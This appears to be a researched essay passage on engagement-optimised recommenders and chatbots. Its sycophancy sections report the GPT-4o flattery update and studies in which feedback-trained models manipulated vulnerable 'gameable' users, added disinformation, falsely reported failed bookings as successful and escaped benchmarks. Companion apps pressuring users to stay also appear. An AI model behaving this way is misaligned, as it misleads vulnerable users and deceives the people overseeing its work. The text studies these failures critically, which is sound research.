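The platform doesn't know which users are fans, but it can find out by offering each user one popular item and one niche item and seeing which they pick. When offered two popular items, users pick something 84% of the time. When offered one of each, ordinary users pick something only 76% of the time, while fans almost always pick the niche item.

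Suppose a company cares about the future and counts each visit only 0.1% less than the one before (a discount factor of 0.999). All of a user's visits together then count as much as 1,000 visits today. Trying a niche item on an ordinary user loses only about 0.1 of a visit, because the company quickly learns that the user doesn't like it. Finding a fan gains about 155 visits, because the fan's visit rate rises from 84% to nearly 100%. But only one user in 2,000 is a fan, so the average gain is about 0.08 of a visit per user. That is less than the loss, so a company that maximises engagement shows everyone popular items forever.

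If one user in 1,000 were a fan, the gain would be about 0.16, and trying niche items would increase engagement. Besbes and colleagues prove that, however patient the company is, it maximizes engagement by never showing niche items if their fans are rare enough. Visits are a poor guide to benefit here because a fan can't visit more than 100% of the time. A fan's visit rate rises by only 16 percentage points when their benefit rises about two-thousandfold.

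They then compare this policy with one that tries a niche item on each user and drops it if the user doesn't choose it. The table shows the effect of switching to the second policy when fans are extremely rare.

| Discount factor | Engagement | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the current visit matters) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

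Patience reduces the engagement lost under the better policy to 0.011%, but that policy still doesn't maximise engagement. No ordinary test could detect a loss that small, so a company looking at its metrics would see two equally good policies, and the data would give it no reason to pick the one that is far better for users.

The 53.7% depends on the extreme assumption that a handful of people value niche items thousands of times as much as anyone values popular ones. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of values, none of which the platform knew in advance. When few enough people liked niche items, the researchers again found a tiny loss of engagement and a large gain in benefit. The model leaves out boredom and changing tastes, either of which might give a company more reason to offer variety.

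### Why retention is hard to measure

The usual launch test of a week or two is too short to see most people leave. Running the test for longer helps less than one would expect. A test can't show whether a change attracts more users per month, because the company itself decides how many people are in each group. It can measure sessions per user, but Kohavi and colleagues found that these estimates do not become more precise with time. The margin of error is roughly proportional to

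(standard deviation ÷ mean) / √(number of users)

As a test runs, more people take part, which should reduce the error, but the number of sessions per person also varies more relative to the mean. Over 31 days, these two effects nearly cancelled out. To detect a small change in return visits, a company therefore needs to include more users each day rather than run the test for longer.

Kohavi and colleagues also advise against extending a test that is clearly negative after a couple of weeks. They found no experiment at Bing in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. But under that rule, YouTube might well have dropped its demotion of trashy videos, which looked harmful at three weeks and beneficial at three months. The advice may suit search better than video, because people notice a bad search result at once. It may also partly reflect short experiments,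 since a reversal that takes three months won't appear in a one-month test.

Longer studies have their own difficulties. Google's ad studies usually took about three months each, and the team describes having "extremely small data". Long-run effects were often much smaller than the immediate effect of a change, so a seasonal shift could easily hide them. Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* uses a holdout group at Facebook, partly because users can take a long time to adjust their behaviour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) wants platforms to run holdouts of at least 12 months and publish the overall results.

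Asking people directly doesn't easily solve the problem. In a holdout test of Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions", 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those who had the recent changes and a group that had gone six months without them. The second result is weak evidence that the changes were harmless, because most changes to a feed are probably too small a part of anyone's life to show up in such a survey.

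Averages can also mislead when people quit. For example, an app with 800 users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it and 200 who each spend 10 has an average of 26 minutes. If the company makes the feed more aggressive and half of the light users leave, the average rises to 27.8 minutes, although total use has fallen. A careful experiment avoids this error by counting everyone who started, including those who left. But the next experiment will recruit from those who stayed, the people most willing to put up with an aggressive feed. After many rounds, the company may understand very little about why the others left, even if it knows a lot about what keeps its remaining users.

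Retention can also be a late warning sign, as in the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, where the user's sessions keep getting longer until she quits.

### Faults that users cannot see

A return visit is fair evidence that a person got something they recognised as useful, if they could easily have gone elsewhere. Bing's users could see that their results were poor, and people who click on a bad ad find out within seconds. But users often can't check a product's honesty in the same way.

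In an invented example, one chatbot is wrong in 4% of its answers, and its users notice half of the mistakes. A second is wrong in 8%, but it writes so confidently that its users notice only one mistake in ten. Users therefore notice a mistake in 2% of the first chatbot's answers and 0.8% of the second's. If people leave because of the mistakes they notice, the second chatbot will keep more of its users, even though it misleads them in 7.2% of answers and the first does so in 2%. A longer test would help only with mistakes that come to light later, such as bad tax advice that leads to a fine.

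In 2019, Facebook found that many of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users had administrators outside the country, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. The administrators mainly copied posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement. People could easily miss the deception and may well have enjoyed the posts, but their enjoyment was not evidence that the pages were what they appeared to be.

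Unfair treatment can be just as hard to detect from the overall retention rate. If 80% of users return each month, and a product starts treating 5% of users so badly that only 60% of that group return, overall retention drops from 80% to 79%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a 1% change for all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. A company can find the problem by measuring each group separately, but it has to know which groups to measure. Even then, people with no good alternative may return however badly the product treats them.

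Retention data leave out people who don't use the product. In the campus experiment, 83% of students who were not on TikTok would have paid to have it switched off at their university for four weeks, as would 56% of those not on Instagram.

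## Chatbots trained and launched on user approval

Users find it hard to recognise flattery as a fault because it is pleasant and usually confirms something they already believe. In chatbots, unwarranted flattery or agreement is called sycophancy. Developers can encourage it by accident when they use people's ratings of replies as a reward signal.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Two accounts describe how this went wrong at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports on interviews the New York Times conducted later that year with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

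GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI, the April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. They involved user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings probably made matters worse because they can favour agreeable replies. The Times similarly reports that teams at OpenAI concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

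Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user asks whether a café that serves soggy cereal is a good business idea. Suppose also that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score the candid reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
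| 35% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 65% | 0.67 | 0.76 |

If the weight starts at 20% and each of three changes adds 15 points, any one of them leaves the candid reply well ahead. All three together put the flattering reply ahead, and training then makes flattery more likely. (The café is real in the sense that a user mockingly proposed it to the updated model, which replied that the idea "has potential".)

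Engineers had produced many versions of the update. According to the Times, they kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave these to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the replies from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI says in its own account that its offline tests generally looked good and that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but it does not mention return visits, so the Times is the only source for them. Return visits are supposed to reveal problems that approval misses, but here they apparently rose along with approval, at least during the test.

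OpenAI and the Times differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI writes that some thought the model "felt" slightly off but worried more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Times reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for its models discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

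OpenAI launched the model because of "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong. It started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The Times reports that A/B testers liked HH but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. This may be because people rate replies one at a time. A compliment may be welcome once but ridiculous by the twentieth time, especially when users learn from each other online that the model calls everyone a genius. But vocal users are not typical, and many others may have kept enjoying the model.

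In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It soon added that it would let faults of this kind block a launch. Weighting long-term satisfaction would help if users tire of flattery, but would do little about flattery they continue to enjoy.

### From the rollback to the retirement of GPT-4o

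OpenAI described the version it restored as having more balanced behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this was a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. The company chose GG over an earlier version because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore left hundreds of millions of people with a chatbot that was still sycophantic, though less so than the version it replaced.

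In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had meant to shut down GPT-4o when GPT-5 launched, but Altman restored it for paying users within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

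GPT-5 was roughly the opposite of the April update, in that outside experts considered it safer and some users liked it less. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack messages. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. He also described the competition as the fiercest OpenAI had ever faced, so the safer personality may not have been the main reason for the target.

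OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts that at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users. If 0.1% is a share of all users, the share among those who could choose it was higher. Some of those paying users tried to rebuild it at home using OpenAI's developer interface. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model remained available there.

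The episode has since reached the courts. In *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (June 2026), Tech Times reported that 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects. Eight states sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits accuse OpenAI of manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency, citing sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence. The states also allege that the company falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable".

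### How flattery affects trust

The GPT-4o episode can't show how much flattery alone changed users' opinion of the model, because the update changed other things too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of flattery on users' opinions in experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

They first measured how often 11 leading models took the user's side. One test used 2,000 posts from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and strangers vote on who behaved badly. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often.

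The advice figure counts only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model was 885 of 3,027. It therefore doesn't show that chatbots endorse almost everything people tell them. Cheng and colleagues report that models still endorsed actions much more often than people did under other ways of counting the unclear replies.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum. They read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong, and wrote a message to the other person. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to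 treat each participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
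| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. A preprint of the same paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covered only the live chat and the experiment that varied tone, and gave 9% for both, so the 15% presumably comes from the experiment that varied the source. In the live chat, the sycophantic model made people 13% more likely to say they would use it again and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the conflict. In their messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

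The results on trust matter most for companies that rely on what users tell them. The integrity questionnaire covered, among other things, whether the adviser was truthful and genuine. In the imagined disputes, people gave the sycophantic reply higher marks for integrity, even though it told them they had behaved well when the forum had judged that they had behaved badly. Reported trust can therefore rise while trustworthiness falls. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with a survey question about trust would still be rewarding the model for flattery.

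Participants do not seem to have recognised the flattery. They called the sycophantic AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one. Telling them that an AI had written the reply made them trust it less but did not make it less persuasive, so a "written by AI" label would not protect people's judgement.

An important weakness of the experiments is that they compare approval only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval. In the live chat, the critical model had instructions to treat whatever participants had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Nobody knows who was at fault in those conflicts, and condemning every participant is no more honest than absolving them all. The evidence that people misplace their trust is therefore stronger in the imagined disputes, where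 an outside judgement exists, even though the live chat is more realistic. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single conversation and did not track whether anybody came back or apologised.

Another problem with using Reddit's votes as the standard is that a model may honestly disagree with the forum. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by comparing each model with itself. They asked seven models to comment on the narrator of a post, then gave them the same post as though the user had written it. In one example, a juror recognises the defendant as a bully from college, keeps quiet about it and pushes for a conviction. A model asked about the narrator called this highly unethical. When the post was presented as the user's own, the model said the moment must have been surprising and intense, and suggested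 that disclosing the connection might have been better.

Models withheld between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical judgements when they addressed the user directly. Most withheld more when told that the user was lonely, distressed or in one of several other moods. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because the researchers asked for an evaluation of the narrator but did not ask for one when the post was the user's own. People may also keep quiet when a friend tells them a story without asking for a verdict. But shifts from approval to criticism were much rarer.

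### Comparisons with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot, which the earlier experiments lacked, that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot.

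People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. They also became nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They did not spend less time with other people, but they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small and would put the average person in the sycophantic group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group.

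Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the fall in satisfaction partly to people comparing the humans in their lives with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt better understood by those humans than by the chatbot, with a gap of 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. A product can therefore become more attractive by making its alternatives seem worse, much as a social app can benefit by making people who don't use it feel left out.

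In another study, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, without labels, and chose which one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say its advice was the most objective. This casts doubt on the idea that personality settings will solve sycophancy, which was part of OpenAI's response to the April episode, because many people given the choice will pick the sycophantic chatbot, including some who know that another gives better advice.

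In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Blame is not the same as willingness to apologise, but this result weakens Cheng and colleagues' earlier finding. Some of the difference they found between the sycophantic and critical chatbots may have come from the critical one making people more contrite, rather than the sycophantic one making them less so.

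### When flattering advice still helps

The strongest counter-evidence comes from economics. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as choosing investments, forecasting a stock price or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, some chatted with an ordinary AI model, and others chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

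The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after the chat than people who had no chat. They should have ended up further apart if they had simply absorbed the model's arguments. The chat also slightly improved accuracy in tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chat would push people apart.

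They suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a chatbot always rates ideas two points too high on a ten-point scale. A user who has learned this reads an 8 as a 6, so the flattery does no harm. If an update makes the chatbot add four points instead, an idea worth 4 also gets an 8, and the user reads it as a 6 until they notice the change. On this account, a sudden increase in sycophancy, like the one in the April update, is more dangerous than steady sycophancy. The results fit this reasonably well. The more sycophantic model brought people together less than the ordinary one did, though it did not push them apart compared with no chat.

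People can allow for a chatbot's flattery only if they can find out how much it inflates the chatbot's assessments. They can eventually check a stock forecast against the stock's price, but they have no similar way to check a chatbot's judgment of a quarrel with a sister. That may be why flattery seems to do more harm in studies of personal conflicts than in studies of investment decisions.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that users rated the more sycophantic model as less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. The average sycophancy of 102 other models was similar to that of the ordinary model in their study, with no upward trend over time. They conclude that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation that users like best. If so, training on approval would not push a company to make its chatbot ever more flattering, and the outcry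 over HH would be the expected reaction to a model that exceeded that amount. But the company would also have no reason to go below the level users like best, which still includes many more arguments for their side than against it.

### Training directly for an audience's approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on approval alone, whereas the GPT-4o update used user ratings as one signal among several. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote competing messages about the same subject. Another AI model played twenty audience members, who each commented on the messages and picked a favourite. The researchers then trained each writing model on the winning messages and, in one version, also on the audience's comments.

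A different model checked the messages for problems. The table shows results for training that included the comments. A 50% win rate would mean the audience had no preference between the trained model and the original.

| Task and problem | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with the problem before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
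| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In the paper's most striking result, a 7.5% gain in engagement for Qwen's social media posts came with 188.6% more disinformation. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, so over 95% were still free of it after training. In one case, the trained model inflated the death toll from a news article, although the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

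After training, Llama's posts were more popular and contained less disinformation, so approval and honesty need not conflict. Llama may have had more room to improve, because before training it made things up more often than Qwen did even after training. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often after training but won hardly any more customers.

Simulated audiences may not react like real ones. El and Zou checked this for Llama's sales pitches by showing real people pairs of pitches. People preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 comparisons, very close to the simulated result. El and Zou did not run this check for the news posts, where disinformation increased the most.

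### The heaviest users

Heavy use raises every engagement metric. Before the April update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how heavy users were doing. They ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, surveyed more than 4,000 users, and held a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most.

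That does not show that heavy use harmed them, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot, and lonely people may use it longer. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's joint summary, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, calls the findings on extended use correlations. The features the researchers assigned at random seem to have mattered less. A more engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than a neutral voice or plain text, and *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), in a review of earlier work, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

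Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Dependence tended to increase with non-personal conversations, especially among heavy users. Emotional conversations were rare, and even among heavy users, only a small group had them for a large share of their use. The researchers warn that effects on so few people may not show up in the platform-wide averages that companies watch.

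*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, had similar findings and leaves similar doubts. Researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The researchers included the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, counting their use as zero, so the results don't cover only those who continued. But they lost touch with nearly two thirds of the original group, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

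The most detailed evidence comes from people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the conversations of 19 such users, many of them from a support group. They developed 28 categories and used an AI model to label the 391,562 messages in the logs. Users expressed delusional ideas in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

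The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Their broad definition includes summarising what the user has just said to show understanding, which good counsellors also do. The 37.5% of the chatbots' messages that ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas is a more telling figure.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to run longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient. If such messages make conversations longer, a developer that rewarded long conversations would be rewarding declarations of love and claims of sentience. But the relationship may run the other way, since people who are already attached talk for longer and are more likely to bring up love. The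 sample also can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers chose only logs in which a user appeared to be deluded.

Some products go further and make it harder to leave. Moore and colleagues cite research finding that companion apps, chatbots designed as friends or partners, used emotional manipulation when users tried to end a conversation. An app that does this will have longer sessions. Milder versions exist in general-purpose chatbots. The team that tested HH complained that it was too eager to keep the conversation going. ChatGPT often ends its replies with offers ("Would you like me to..."), which some Reddit users believe are there to increase engagement.

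OpenAI had seen signs of such attachment years earlier through Replika, a companion app that used its technology. Many of Replika's users fell in love with their chatbots, and some were distraught when the app began charging for erotic messages. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Severe cases are a small share of all use. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some of them would have been ill or lonely without ChatGPT, so these are not counts of people it harmed. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the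 risk, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Even if all 560,000 stopped using ChatGPT, the drop in weekly users would be too small to stand out from ordinary fluctuations.

### What people value in a warm chatbot

Many users had good reasons to like GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from a friendly chatbot by practising social skills with it or using it as a kind of journal. The psychologist also warned that some could feel something like grief if they lost it.

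In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery merely irritating, and some had worked out how to detect it, for example by proposing deliberately bad ideas or asking the same question in different ways. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation and said it helped. The researchers argue against eliminating sycophancy entirely. Their evidence comes from people who chose to post about the subject, and people who feel helped may still have been misled.

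Part of this disagreement may come from treating warmth and flattery as the same thing. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm tone did not change how much a sycophantic reply affected people's judgement of their own behaviour or their willingness to make amends. In principle, a chatbot could therefore tell people kindly that they were wrong. Developers may find this hard, because other research suggests that training a model to be warm also makes it much more sycophantic, especially towards users who reveal that they are vulnerable.

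Some people also return to chatbots because they lack better support, yet they would count as satisfied returning users in the usage data. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, several of them through a four-week diary. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal ones. They valued a listener who was always available, cost little and did not judge them. They also described dependence and one-sided validation, and many continued despite knowing the risks. One had stopped therapy because of the cost. Another said they wished they had a person to talk to and would not want anyone else to be in their position.

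## Who is treated unfairly when engagement is the target

The people most at risk from a chatbot have little effect on its usage figures, and the same is true of other groups that a product treats badly. Optimizing for engagement can be unfair in at least three ways. It can concentrate harm on a small share of users. It can give some people who post or advertise much less reach than others, which also affects the people who would have seen their posts. It can also reproduce prejudices from reactions so quick that the users themselves might disown them.

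### How an average hides the people it harms

Suppose users spend an average of 60 minutes a day on an app, and its engineers test a change that raises the average by 2%. The change hardly affects the habits of 95% of users, but the other 5% spend an extra 20 minutes a day on the app and regret it.

| Users | Minutes a day before | After | Change | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% who hardly change | 60 | 60.2 | +0.4% | 17% |
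| 5% drawn into heavy use | 60 | 80 | +33% | 83% |
| Everyone | 60 | 61.2 | +2% | 100% |

The change would pass an ordinary launch test. If the company puts 100,000 users in each group, and daily use has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, the margin of error for the difference between the averages is

1.96 × 60 × √(2/100,000) ≈ 0.5 minutes

The average rise of 1.2 minutes is well outside its margin of error. But for the 95%, the rise of 0.2 minutes is smaller than its margin of error, so the test can't show that the change affected them. For the 5%, the rise of 20 minutes has a margin of only about 2.4, so the company could easily detect it if it knew which users to look at. A breakdown by country or age might not identify these users, because they could be spread across every country and age group. Counting how many people in each group use the app for more than two hours a day would probably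 be more informative.

Engagement data also give some users more influence than others. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement. A model trained on this data therefore learns mainly from the heaviest users, including any who wish they used the product less, but it ranks everyone's feed.

### A model that learned whom to manipulate

In the example, the engineers accidentally harmed 5% of users with a change that was the same for everyone. A chatbot can also learn to treat people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They did this in rounds, collecting new ratings of the latest version's replies each time.

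In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, for example about being tempted to take drugs. Some were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A small group of users can influence training, though this may seem odd. Suppose most users rate sound advice 0.7 and encouragement 0.1, while the gameable 2% rate sound advice 0.2 and encouragement 0.9.

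| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 0.116 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.690 |
| Encourages only the gameable users | 0.704 |

Targeting the gameable 2% of users raises the average rating by only 0.014, but it doesn't lower the ratings from the other 98%, so training still reinforces it. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened when the gameable group was even smaller. This matters because the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is far below 2%.

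The model distinguished users by their background descriptions, which the researchers had generated to imply that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. This made gameable users easier to identify than they would be in real life. However, the results held when the researchers removed the hints of gullibility, and chatbots that remember past conversations would have plenty of other cues.

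Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not catch the problem, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as it had before training. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was easier to spot because nearly everyone got it. A tester who doesn't resemble the gameable users would see nothing wrong with a model that targets those users.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in a setting where the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool, this filter led it to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim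 that failed bookings had succeeded.

The experiment's models were small by current standards (the largest, a version of Gemma 2, had 27 billion parameters). No real users took part, so the experiment can't show how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves. But it does give a reason to prefer paid raters to users as a source of ratings. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

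### Measuring the most exposed users

One way to protect a minority of users is to account for them in the recommender's training objective. Stray and colleagues describe a method, which Singh and colleagues proposed in 2021, for items that are harmless one at a time but may do harm in quantity. The method ranks users by the proportion of "unhealthy" items in their recommendations, averages that proportion among the most exposed users (say, the top 5%), and penalises the recommender for that average during training. Finance uses the same measure, called conditional value at risk, to describe how bad an investment's worst outcomes are likely to be.

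Here are two invented feeds with the same average exposure:

| Feed | Unhealthy share for 95% of users | For the other 5% | Average | Average for the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 2% | 62% | 5% | 62% |

A limit on average exposure would treat the two feeds as equal, so the company would choose B if its engagement were slightly higher. B does much worse under a penalty on exposure among the most exposed 5% of users. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the approach as increasing positive feedback while limiting each user's cumulative exposure to health risks. According to Stray and colleagues, the approach improved both the worst case and the average case, so protecting the most exposed users did not increase everyone else's exposure.

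Somebody still has to decide what counts as unhealthy, and the answer can depend on the viewer. A diet video is fine for most people but may be bad for someone with an eating disorder, particularly if they see fifty like it. YouTube has a simpler safeguard for teenagers, which reduces repeated recommendations of certain kinds of video. It started with three categories and now covers six, which YouTube chose with a committee of outside experts. Because the safeguard is based on age, YouTube doesn't have to work out which teenagers are vulnerable, but adults with the same difficulties aren't covered.

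To protect users more precisely, the company would have to infer who is ill. But Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform that detects an eating disorder may, or even must, withhold dieting videos from a person who has asked for them. The same inference could also be used to harm vulnerable users, since the model in the therapy experiment needed to identify them to exploit them.

Heavy exposure among a few people does not prove that a recommender caused it. Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reports on a study of 1,181 Americans who shared their browsing data in the second half of 2020. Exposure to extremist videos was concentrated in a small group already predisposed to them, and recommendations did not generally lead other people to them. The researchers thought YouTube's 2019 changes to its recommender might be part of the reason. A penalty on the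 most exposed users would reduce what the recommender adds to their exposure, but it can't stop people from searching for the videos.

### Who sees a job advertisement

Engagement ranking also affects what people never see, and the best evidence comes from advertising. Whenever Facebook has space to show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads whose target audience includes that user. It considers how much each advertiser will pay and how relevant the ad is likely to be to the user. In a simplified version, an ad's score is the price offered per click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click.

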